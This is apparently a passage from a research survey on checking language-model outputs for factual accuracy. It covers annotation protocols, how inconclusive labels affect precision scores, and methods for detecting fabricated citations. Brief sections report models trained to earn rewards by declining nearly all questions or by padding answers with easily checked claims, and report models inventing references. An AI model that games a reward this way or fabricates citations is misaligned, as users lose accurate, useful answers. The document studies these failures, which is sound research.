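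Annotators must record enough for someone else to repeat the judgement. Niwa and colleagues asked for the link, the quoted passage and the time of annotation, and their form had a separate entry for pages that did not settle the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues saved every evidence page in the Internet Archive in case it disappeared. Wührl and colleagues kept only the refined queries that worked. Failed queries are worth keeping too, because they help show whether an inconclusive label followed a careful search or a poor one.

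Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims using the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. This kind of check can find passages that do not justify the label, but it cannot show that the first annotator missed a better source, because the people relabeling do not search for evidence themselves.

### When searching makes people believe false claims

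A strict protocol takes more work than telling annotators to look things up. But Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that the simpler instruction can make people more likely to believe misinformation. In five experiments, people in the United States judged popular news articles. The correct answer was taken to be the most common verdict among a panel of professional fact-checkers. The table gives the rise in the probability that a participant rated a false or misleading article as true.

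| Experiment | Comparison | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | people encouraged to search, against people who were not | 5.7 points |
| 2 | the same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | as in 2, but months after publication | 6.6 points |
| 4 | as in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | crowdworkers required to use Google, against crowdworkers who were not | 10.7 points |

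In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed their answer to "false".

Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics or phrases for which a search engine has little reliable material to return. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people searched for and what Google showed them. Searches using the article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also contained "engineered" returned unreliable sites, and none of the others did. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results contained a sizeable share of unreliable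 sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison was not randomised, so poor results may not fully explain the rise.

The results also call for caution because the fact-checkers agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a firmer majority verdict, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, and *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* likewise reports greater belief in both true and false articles. Searching seems to have made people more willing to believe articles in general.

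Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, replied that the problem is how people search. They reanalysed the queries from the fifth experiment and found that people who correctly identified a false article had run more queries, 1.82 on average against 1.53, and had used fewer words from the headline. They then split 200 people into five groups. Four groups each saw a different tip next to the search results, such as using their own words, and the fifth saw none. The tips did not significantly improve the quality of the sites returned. People told to read all the results before writing a query did best, with 77.8% identifying the false article compared with 60.0% of those who got no tip. But each group had only about 40 people, and Elsweiler and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. On-screen advice is evidently weak, whereas building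 the first query into the tool, as Wührl and colleagues did, does not depend on annotators following advice.

Other studies found that searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before it. *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) is more relevant to annotation because it tested paid crowdworkers. Some workers rated 368 articles without any research, while others had to search and paste in their search terms and a link to the best evidence they found. The average rating of about 15 workers who had searched predicted a journalist's ratings as well as the average of three other journalists did. The average rating of 54 workers who had not searched was a worse predictor than the average of two journalists.

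The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Resnick and colleagues measured how closely workers' ratings agreed with a journalist's across both true and false articles. That agreement can improve even if belief in some false articles rises. Their workers also rated the articles months after publication and had to pass a quiz beforehand. More people failed the quiz in the group that had to search, so the workers who remained in that group may have been more diligent.

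A third group of workers looked at links that others had found instead of searching for their own. They agreed with one another more than the searchers did, but the average of a large group predicted the journalists' judgments less well. Resnick and colleagues suspect that seeing the same links led workers to make the same mistakes. This could also happen in JSFactCheckBench, where all three annotators see the same pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than if each had searched alone.

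Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so paying people is evidently not enough to prevent the problem. But those workers had little guidance, wrote their own queries and were judging recent, popular news. An annotator checking a research claim in PubMed will find far fewer sites that repeat a rumour, so the percentages do not apply to that kind of work. Searching with the claim's own wording is still risky, especially on the open web, where pasting in a model's sentence will tend to bring up pages that say the same thing.

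### Signs of a bad search

If every passage an annotator records also appears in a search snippet or an abstract, the annotator has probably not opened the papers. BEAR-FACT's protocol had annotators start from abstracts, which are often enough to check a simple claim about a treatment. An abstract is less likely to specify which patients the brenolide study excluded. Asking annotators for a passage from the methods or results section forces them to open the paper.

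When annotators can't get past a paywall, they label the claim inconclusive, and these labels cluster around particular journals. Niwa and colleagues did not let annotators use pages that required payment or a login, and their program skipped PDF files because long documents would have taken too much time. For research reports, those two rules would exclude much of the relevant literature. A project needs access to journals and a separate code for "could not open", so that these cases are not mistaken for missing evidence.

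Five pages that repeat one press release count as one source, and the annotator should trace them back to it. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories, which makes one false report look like several. Annotators can recognize copied pages by a shared odd phrase or wrong number.

AI-written pages make copying harder to spot, since a model can reword the same claim for each page. Aslett and colleagues ran their last experiment in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so searching the open web may be riskier now than they found. An unnamed author and a lack of traceable sources are warning signs. Accepting only pages older than the model's output at least rules out pages that copied from it. None of the four datasets measures how often annotators rely on AI-written pages.

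Poor queries are the hardest failure to see because the record doesn't show the papers they missed. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, examined the PubMed searches behind 137 systematic reviews, which are meant to find every relevant study on a question. They found errors in 92.7% of the searches, and 78.1% had an error that could cause relevant studies to be missed. More than half lacked synonyms, and about half missed variant forms of a word. Others misapplied PubMed's rules. For example, an asterisk normally finds every ending of a word but has no effect inside quotation marks.

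The people who wrote those searches had planned and published them, so an annotator with three minutes is unlikely to do better. If a single paper can settle the claim, missing ten others does little harm, but if the claim is that no trial has tested brenolide in older patients, missing one trial can reverse the label. A project can test its query beforehand by checking whether it returns a few papers already known to be relevant, and can also search a second database. *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews* cites an older study on a narrow topic in which searching only MEDLINE, the main database behind PubMed, missed half of the studies.

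## Labelling claims that the search leaves open

An annotator marks a claim such as "brenolide prevents heart failure" inconclusive if they have run the agreed searches, read every paper they could open, and still cannot call it supported or contradicted. In four studies that counted inconclusive claims, between a quarter and two fifths of claims received this label or an equivalent. A project's precision score therefore depends heavily on how it treats them.

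### What "inconclusive" can mean

There are at least five reasons why the brenolide claim might stay open:

- No evidence exists, because nobody has run a trial.
- Evidence exists but the annotator did not find it, perhaps because the trial used the drug's development code instead of its name.
- The evidence conflicts, as when two good trials disagree.
- The annotator found a relevant trial but cannot interpret its statistics.
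- The claim is too vague to test. "Brenolide is good for the heart" names no patients and no outcome.

The project needs a better search if evidence is missing, a specialist if the evidence is difficult, and a reworded claim if the claim is vague. If annotators write only "inconclusive", the project cannot tell which of these it needs.

When annotators left a medical claim open, Wührl and colleagues asked them how confident they were that a longer search would find evidence. The annotators could not say for 54.1% of the 447 open claims. For about 21%, they were pretty or very confident that evidence existed, including for the claim that being trapped in a fire causes post-traumatic stress disorder. For about 24%, they were pretty or very sure that none existed, including for the claim that strontium in "chem trails" causes cancer. These are guesses by people without medical training, but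 they suggest that some 90 claims were open only because the search had missed existing evidence.

More searching does not always settle a claim. Song and colleagues re-examined 15 claims that were inconclusive after annotators had seen only the titles and snippets of Google results. Reading the full pages settled one, a claim about Google's Angular software. Two others were too vague to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists finding Roman weapons "on a sweltering summer afternoon". New Google searches on the remaining 12 turned up weak evidence against one, about how batteries discharge, and left 11 open. The sample is tiny, and a specialist database might have done better than Google.

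Only 7 of the 135 inconclusive claims in that study were inconclusive because of conflicting evidence. Such conflicts are probably more common in research reports, where studies often disagree. *VeriTrail* (2025), which tests whether source documents support a model's statements, gave annotators a separate label for conflicting evidence with no clear resolution, but merged it into "inconclusive" for scoring. Under Huang and colleagues' guidelines, a claim counts as supported only if no equally or more credible source contradicts any part of it. A claim backed by a good trial of brenolide would therefore still count as supported if a supplement shop's website contradicted it, but not if a second good trial did.

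Wührl and colleagues' test of ten claims with larger groups provides a little evidence on whether annotators leave claims open because they do not understand what they find. The laypeople left seven claims open by majority vote, and the group with biomedical training found support for two of those seven.

Niwa and colleagues labelled untestable claims "unevaluable" rather than inconclusive. These claims make up 9.1% of JSFactCheckBench. One example is the claim that Japan allocates a "large" budget to scholarships for international students. If the claim gave a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen, annotators would check it as usual. The claim that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994 is precise, and is inconclusive only if the available pages do not give the time.

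Some projects also use the "inconclusive" label for disagreement between annotators. Song and colleagues marked a claim inconclusive when three annotators each chose a different label. This happened to only 2 of the 50 claims that all three had labelled, but harder material would produce more disagreements of this kind.

### How often claims stay open

| Study | Claims | Name of the label | Left open |
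|---|---|---|---|
| Wührl and colleagues | medical claims from Twitter | unverifiable | 447 of 1,448 (30.9%) |
| Song and colleagues | claims from model answers | inconclusive | 135 of 320 (42.2%) |
| Niwa and colleagues | claims from chatbot answers | not enough information | 559 of 1,913 (29.2%) |
| *FactReview* | claims in research papers | unverified | 1,900 of 7,300 (26.0%) |

*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks a manuscript's claims during peer review. The figure in the table comes from 60 papers for which annotators listed every claim. For another 240 papers, annotators labelled only claims that affected the main contribution or raised a specific concern, and they left 20% of those unverified.

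The percentages partly reflect each study's rules. Song and colleagues' annotators could not open the pages behind the snippets, and Wührl and colleagues' annotators had three minutes to refine a query. Niwa and colleagues' figure rises to 32.2% if the total excludes the unevaluable claims. Their annotators had pages to read for all but two claims, so the label almost always meant that they could not decide the claim from those pages.

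Open claims also differ in kind from those that annotators settle. In Song and colleagues' examples, supported claims read like encyclopedia sentences, and a search result often repeated them almost word for word. Unsupported claims, such as one that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, tended to connect facts that no single result mentioned together. Wührl and colleagues found that claims that something does not cause or treat a disease were harder to support than claims that it does. "Brenolide does not cause kidney damage" may therefore stay open more often than "brenolide causes kidney damage", whichever is true.

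### What the open claims do to precision

Annotators labelled 176 of Song and colleagues' 320 claims as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. These same labels give a precision of 55% (176/320) if inconclusive claims count as wrong, and 95% (176/185) if they are dropped.

The share of claims that are actually true could lie anywhere between two bounds, assuming that the supported and contradicted labels are correct. If every inconclusive claim is false, the share is 55%. If every one is true, it is (176 + 135)/320, or 97%. In general, if a fraction q of the inconclusive claims is true,

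share true = (176 + 135q)/320

If half of the inconclusive claims are true, then 76% of all the claims are true. Dropping the inconclusive claims amounts to assuming that 95% of them are true, the same rate as among the claims the annotators settled. Nothing in the study supports that assumption, given how different the two groups look.

The same calculation for the other two datasets with the necessary counts gives:

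| Dataset | Open claims all false | Open claims dropped | Open claims all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 55% | 95% | 97% |
| Niwa and colleagues, without unevaluable claims | 53% | 79% | 86% |
| Wührl and colleagues, partial support counted as support | 62% | 90% | 93% |

Annotators found evidence against 14% of the claims in JSFactCheckBench but only 3% of those in Song and colleagues' study. A single precision figure does not show this difference, and the two sets of answers look about equally accurate from the first column alone.

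A project can narrow the bounds without settling every open claim. Suppose specialists take 30 of the 135 at random, settle all of them, and find 18 true. The estimate of q is then 0.6, which puts the overall share of true claims at about 80%. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is wide, from roughly 73% to 88%, but it is far narrower than the bounds of 55% to 97%. If the specialists cannot settle some of the 30, those claims need bounds of their own.

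### Rules for merging labels

Projects merge labels at several points, and each rule affects how many claims end up inconclusive.

Under Song and colleagues' formal definitions, a claim with several parts is contradicted if at least one part has evidence only against it, and inconclusive if at least one part has no evidence either way. The brenolide sentence could meet both definitions if evidence contradicts the cohort size and there is no evidence either way on "prevents". Huang and colleagues avoid this overlap by labelling the whole claim contradicted if any part is contradicted.

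Annotators may also disagree with each other. In JSFactCheckBench, a label with evidence overrides one without. If two annotators choose "not enough information" and the third finds a page that supports the claim, the gold label is "supported", because finding evidence counts for more than failing to find it. Majority voting decides the label only when some annotators choose "supported" and others choose "refuted".

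The override recovers missed evidence but also lets through more misreadings. If three annotators work independently and each has a 70% chance of finding evidence that is there, at least one will find it 97% of the time, but a majority will find it only 78% of the time. If each also has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that a page supports a claim the pages do not settle, the override will mislabel such a claim 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a majority vote. The 70% and 5% rates are invented, and annotators who read the same pages will make some of the same mistakes. Still, the override works best when someone checks the passage that a lone annotator relied on.

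Niwa and colleagues count an unsuccessful search as support in one case. If a claim says that something has not happened, and none of the collected pages reports it, annotators mark the claim supported and note that they found nothing. Their example is a claim that Japan's weather agency has made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. The rule is reasonable for a public announcement, which government and news sites would probably have carried. It would be risky for a claim such as "no trial has tested brenolide in older patients", since a trial could easily go unmentioned in ten web pages.

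The last merge happens at scoring. Song and colleagues folded contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported" because so few were contradicted. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, a set of 1,000 user requests that tend to draw errors from language models, chose a middle course. Their hallucination score for an answer is

H = (U + 0.5 × D)/√V

where U is the number of unsupported claims, D the number of "undecidable" ones and V the number of verifiable claims. An answer with 25 verifiable claims, of which 3 are unsupported and 8 undecidable, scores (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. It would score 2.2 if undecidable claims counted in full and 0.6 if they did not count.

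The researchers based the weight of one half on their manual analysis, and it can affect how models compare. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B was no more precise than the 70B version. They attributed this to the larger model's more subjective answers, which led to more undecidable labels. A reader who sees only the final score could mistake a difference in style for a difference in accuracy.

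It is safer to publish the three counts and the bounds alongside any merged score, so that readers can apply a different rule. *FactReview*'s annotators also separately recorded the claim's status and whether the evidence was sufficient, which preserves information that a single label loses.

### An audit of "unsupported" labels

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an audit of what an automatic checker's "unsupported" label means. Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims that *VERISCORE* had labelled. They saw the request, the sentence each claim came from and up to ten web search results, but not the automatic label. They could not search further or use their own knowledge.

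Where the two researchers agreed, they confirmed 97% of *VERISCORE*'s "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. For the other 35%, both found support in the search results that the checker had probably misread or overlooked.

The 65% that they confirmed may not all be false either. The researchers could answer "cannot tell from evidence", and the audit counted that answer as unsupported because *VERISCORE* does. The audit would therefore have confirmed the "unsupported" label on a true claim that the search results did not cover.

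The effect on a score could be large. One untrained model in the same paper averaged 35% precision on biographies. If the audit's rates applied to all its claims, annotators would have found support for 0.97 × 35% + 0.35 × 65%, or about 57%. If the rates were the same for every model, a 10-point gap between two models would shrink to about 6 points.

These figures illustrate the problem and should not be used as corrections. The researchers chose equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so the sample does not represent ordinary output. They also disagreed on 22% of the claims they both labelled, and the percentages exclude those claims. Amatya and colleagues conclude only that *VERISCORE*'s precision is, if anything, too low.

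### Whether annotators should defer to "inconclusive"

The case for freely labelling claims as unresolved is that it keeps people from claiming more than their evidence shows. After checking 227 examples, Thorne and colleagues told *FEVER*'s annotators to err on the side of caution. Only 4 examples had the wrong label. Most of the faulty ones had the right label, but the selected sentences were not enough to justify it. An annotator who relies on background knowledge may well be correct, but nobody else can check the label from the record.

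Counting unsupported claims as errors penalizes true claims that few sources mention. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against web search results, then checked the same claims against only the person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, although its answers had not changed. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Using only Wikipedia also changed the ranking of the models, so the penalty did not affect them all equally. Some of the web support may have come from unreliable pages, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

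Critics also worry that tired annotators will choose the label to save effort. None of these studies tested whether people choose it more often late in a shift, but it is the quickest label to enter in both *FEVER* and JSFactCheckBench, where "supported" and "refuted" require the annotator to record evidence and "not enough information" does not. Huang and colleagues' interface asks for a short justification with each verdict. It also shows how many claims remain and saves the annotator's progress, partly to prevent errors from fatigue. A project could also require a reason and a list of failed queries for every inconclusive label, so that choosing it saves no work.

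Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL, a training method that gives a language model 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four training runs that departed from the published recipe, the model came to decline 97% to 100% of questions. In a run that followed the recipe more closely, it declined almost none, so the points alone did not cause the high rate of declining. A pay scheme that penalizes wrong labels and accepts inconclusive ones creates a similar incentive for annotators, although people are not trained this way.

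The label also matters in training, because a model can earn more by sticking to statements that are easy to look up if the reward treats open claims as failures. The answer about Diego Suarez, which earned a high reward for true remarks about garden designers, shows this incentive. Amatya and colleagues did not show that training with that method, FactGRPO, made the model pad its answers more. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, and no other method that produced long answers had a lower share. Their training run was also only about a tenth as long as the original.

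Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a reward that does not penalise open claims. An answer scores 0 if a checker finds that it contradicts the retrieved web pages, and 1 otherwise. They compared it with a reward based on *VERISCORE*, which penalises every unsupported claim. In long answers, the share of claims counted as incorrect fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with their reward and to 51.7% with the *VERISCORE* one. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by 1.4% with their reward and by 22.8% with the *VERISCORE* one.

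That result suggests that a model can become more factual without being penalised for every open claim. It does not show that removing the penalty caused the improvement, because Chen and colleagues' reward is also all or nothing, while the *VERISCORE* one gives partial credit. Chen and colleagues' reward has a gap that matters for specialised reports. If a model invents a study that no retrieved page mentions, nothing contradicts it and the answer can still earn full marks.

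## Checking that a cited work exists

An invented study is easier to catch by checking its reference than by searching for evidence against it. The brenolide report cites Harding and Pruett (2021), and even an annotator who knows no cardiology can look for that paper. But searches often miss real papers and sometimes turn up traces of invented ones.

### Invented works and real works with wrong details

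Suppose the report's reference list contains this entry:

> Harding J, Pruett L. Brenolide and hospital admission for heart failure: a cohort study. *Journal of Cardiac Cohorts* 2021; 12: 88–97.

If nobody published such a paper, the reference is fabricated, even if Harding, Pruett and the journal are real. If the paper exists but came out in 2020 or has a third author, the reference has wrong details, but a reader can still find the work.

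Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found published papers that cited a real work under the wrong title or a work that could not be found. One paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane, a title that appeared in neither Google Scholar nor DBLP, an index of computer science papers. After a long search by hand, the researchers found the real paper, which had the same authors and conference but a much longer title. Another paper cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which no search found.

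Many references fall between accurate and fabricated. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for programs that check references, distinguishes 14 types of error. An entry can pair real authors with a title they never wrote, give one paper the author list of another, or include a real DOI (the permanent code that publishers register for a paper) that leads to an unrelated work. Conferences have not agreed on which of these errors count as fabrication. A practical test is whether the entry clearly refers to one real work. If it does, the annotator records that work and the wrong details. Otherwise, the reference counts as fabricated.

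Models make both kinds of error because they often write references from memory, predicting one likely word after another. References follow a rigid format, so a model can combine a well-known researcher, a real journal and a title that suits the topic. If the paper is famous, the likeliest words are usually correct. If it is obscure, the model may get the title right but make up the page numbers, or make up the whole reference. The problem is worst for new papers. When Xu and colleagues had 13 models list references, 28% of the references dated 2000 matched no real paper, compared with 99% of those dated 2025.

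Models that can search the web still make errors in references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete reference records. All three models could search the web, but only 50.9% of their records were correct in every field. The share of correct fields was 92.7% for popular papers and 65.0% for recent ones. Some records had a single wrong field, such as the page numbers. In others the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had used details from a different paper. After the models revised their records against entries that a program had fetched from bibliographic databases, 78.3% were correct in every field.

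### The check, step by step

An annotator or a program can check a reference in this order:

1. Parse the citation into authors, title, venue, year and identifier. If a program does this from a PDF, compare the result with the original, because a title cut in half will match nothing.
2. Resolve the identifier. Follow the DOI or preprint number, if there is one, and read the title of the work it leads to. A working DOI proves only that some paper exists.
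3. Search for the title in several databases. Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover most fields, PubMed covers medicine and DBLP covers computer science. Each lacks papers that the others have.
4. Compare the title, authors, venue and year of the closest match with those in the citation.
5. Search by hand. Try the open web and earlier versions of preprints, then look in the journal volume or proceedings where the work should be.
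6. Call the reference fabricated only if the place it names does not exist or holds an unrelated work, and no search finds a similar one.

The last two steps follow *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026). Checking the proceedings is slow but gives the most conclusive answer. Xu and colleagues went through the complete proceedings of a 2021 operating-systems conference to confirm that a cited paper called "Heimdallr" was not in them.

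Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from four collections of research papers, and their figures show why one database search is not enough. The first search, in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing websites and other non-academic entries cut this to 2.33%, and correcting badly parsed titles cut it to 1.54%. These two steps, which the researchers took before trying Google Scholar, accounted for about two thirds of the unmatched references.

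For step 4, programs usually combine the fields into a score. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, use

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

where each field gets a similarity from 0 to 100. A reference passes at 80 or above, counts as partly matched from 60 to 79, and counts as probably fabricated below 60. Suppose the closest match to the Harding and Pruett entry scores 95 on title and 40 on venue. If the authors match fully, S is 57 + 25 + 6 = 88 and the reference passes. If none of them match, S is 63 and somebody has to look at it.

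Neralla and colleagues tried the score on 100 references that people had already confirmed as fabricated. It passed 6, rated 28 as partly matched and rated 66 as probably fabricated. Among the 28, title similarity averaged 93.6 but author similarity only 8.1, so a program that compared titles alone would have accepted many of them. The test set contained no real references, so the test could not measure how often the program wrongly flags real ones.

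An annotator should open the cited work itself, or at least its page in the journal or proceedings, because other records of a work do not prove that it exists. Xu and colleagues traced one reference, on detecting tampered computer chips, that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. The journal's archive has no such article, and the volume and page numbers do not fit the journal's records for that year. Bienz and colleagues found the title of another doubtful reference on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper. The file had empty figures and was uploaded on the submission deadline of the conference whose paper cited it.

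Deep research reports often cite web addresses instead of journal articles, and these need a slightly different check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, opened each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine. They took an archived copy as evidence that the page had existed and gone offline, and counted the address as invented if there was no copy. They left out addresses that returned a "forbidden" error, because nearly all of those pages were live but blocked automated visitors. Some of the addresses they counted as invented may belong to real pages that the archive never saved.

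### Why a real work can fail to match

A failed match has many innocent explanations:

- The work is a book, report or website that the databases do not index.
- The authors changed the title of a preprint, and the citation uses the old one.
- The original title is not in English, and whoever cited the work translated it.
- The citation contains a typing error or leaves out the subtitle.
- The paper is too new for the databases.
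- The databases cover a publisher unevenly. Bienz and colleagues had this problem with USENIX, which publishes computing conferences.
- A trusted website supplied the wrong title.

The last cause can spread one mistake to many papers. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known paper, AugMix, in 16 conference papers. They traced it to the citation button on OpenReview, which many conferences use for peer review. All those authors probably got the error from that button.

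Among references flagged as possibly nonexistent, innocent causes can easily outnumber fabrications. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references in published papers, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking each flagged reference at least twice. They found that 1,301 were real academic works, 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources, and 136 were real works cited with wrong details. They could not trace the other 603, or 24% of those flagged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a few of these may be internal or restricted documents.

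### How often models invent references

Xu and colleagues asked models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked for references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. In both studies, the models listed references mostly from memory. Rao and colleagues studied the links in longer answers by systems that could search the web.

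| Study | Systems | Share with no matching work or page |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models released from December 2024 to September 2025 | 14% (DeepSeek V3.1) to 95% (Hunyuan A13B) |
| Naser | 10 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | 11% (GPT-5-mini) to 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Rao and colleagues | 8 models with web search, from 2024 and 2025 | 3% to 9% of web addresses |
| Rao and colleagues | deep research agents from OpenAI and Google, 2025 | 3.5% and 13.3% of web addresses |

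The rates in the first two rows are probably a little too high. In a sample of 75 references that Naser's program had classed as fabricated, a model with web search found that 8 were real. The rates also depend on the request. All ten of Naser's models did worse when he asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the models gave any.

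Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invent 10.7% of the web addresses they cite, against 4.8% for models that run a simple search. The agents' average mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per report on average, so a typical report would contain about 15 invented ones, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's agent.

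Nearly all these systems are more than a year old, and current rates could be much lower. Bienz and colleagues tried to get ChatGPT 5 to fabricate a whole reference and never succeeded, though its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. They do not report how many times they tried. In Xu and colleagues' test, 51% of GPT-5's references had no match. The most likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT can look papers up. Xu and colleagues turned on search in some runs, but they used an outside service that may not have given the models their full search tools.

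However, newer models are not always safer. In Naser's study, OpenAI's small model improved from 45% to 11% between generations, while Anthropic's worsened from 49% to 57%.

Models can also remove most dead links themselves. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and had them correct their answers. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses. The researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, and most were live. An annotation project could run such a tool before anyone sees the report.

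### Fabricated references in published papers

Annotators cannot confirm a reference by finding it in another paper's bibliography, because published papers also contain fabricated references. In the best-known case, GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, or 1.1% (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). A member of GPTZero's staff reviewed every flagged reference, according to Fortune (2026).

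In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two likely fabricated references, a much higher figure than GPTZero's for the same conference. Part of the gap arises because they count real works whose author lists are largely wrong, though they ignore wrong venues and years. They also count likely cases, while GPTZero counted only cases that a person had confirmed and presented its total as a minimum.

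Audits that compare the same venues over time agree better on the direction:

| Audit | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: eight AI and security conferences | 0.89% of papers a year on average, 2020–2024 | 1.61% in 2025 |
| Bienz and colleagues: four high-performance computing conferences | no papers in 2021 | 13 of 353 papers in 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues: biomedical papers in PubMed Central | 1 paper in 2,828 in 2023 | 1 in 277 in early 2026 |

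The first two rows include some real works with wrong titles. The third row comes from a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, which Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) summarises. The rate was 1 in 458 in 2025, and the 2026 figure covers only the first seven weeks of the year.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the total without deciding which individual references were fabricated. The share of references with no match had been stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They treated that stable share as the normal rate of typing errors and database gaps, and counted only the excess over it. For example, if the share rose from 1.0% to 1.4%, the excess in a million references would be 4,000. For 2025, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references across three preprint collections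 (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Their data ended in August, so the estimate depends on the trend having continued to December. It also depends on ordinary errors not having become more common. But the researchers compared only titles, so they missed any fabricated reference with a real paper's title.

The two estimates for PubMed Central differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 1 in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Zhao and colleagues put the excess at 0.27% in August 2025, or about 1 in 370. Topaz's figure averages over a longer period that includes 2023, when fabrication was rarer, but that cannot explain most of the difference. Topaz's group checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the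 other 23% (HealthDay, 2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references probably contain most of the fabricated ones. The rise over time is more trustworthy than either estimate of the rate.

### How far to trust an automatic checker

Since most references are real, most of the references that even a good checker flags can be false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 references are fabricated, a checker that catches 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones will flag 90 of the 100 fabricated references and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about 15% of its 585 flags are right.

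In general, if a share p of references is fabricated, the checker catches a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the real ones, then

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The same checker's flags are more often right on a model's own references, because more of those references are fabricated. If 10% are fabricated, 67% of the flags are right, and if 30% are, 89% are right. Even when only 15% of the flags are right, the checker reduces the number of references people have to examine from 10,000 to 585 and misses only 10 fabricated ones. But a project that counted those flags as fabrications would report a fabrication rate of nearly 6% instead of 1%.

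Kim and colleagues measured d and f for a range of checkers on a public part of *HALLMARK* containing 1,119 references. Their "bad" references include real works with wrong details as well as fabricated ones. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that 2% of references are bad.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
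| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

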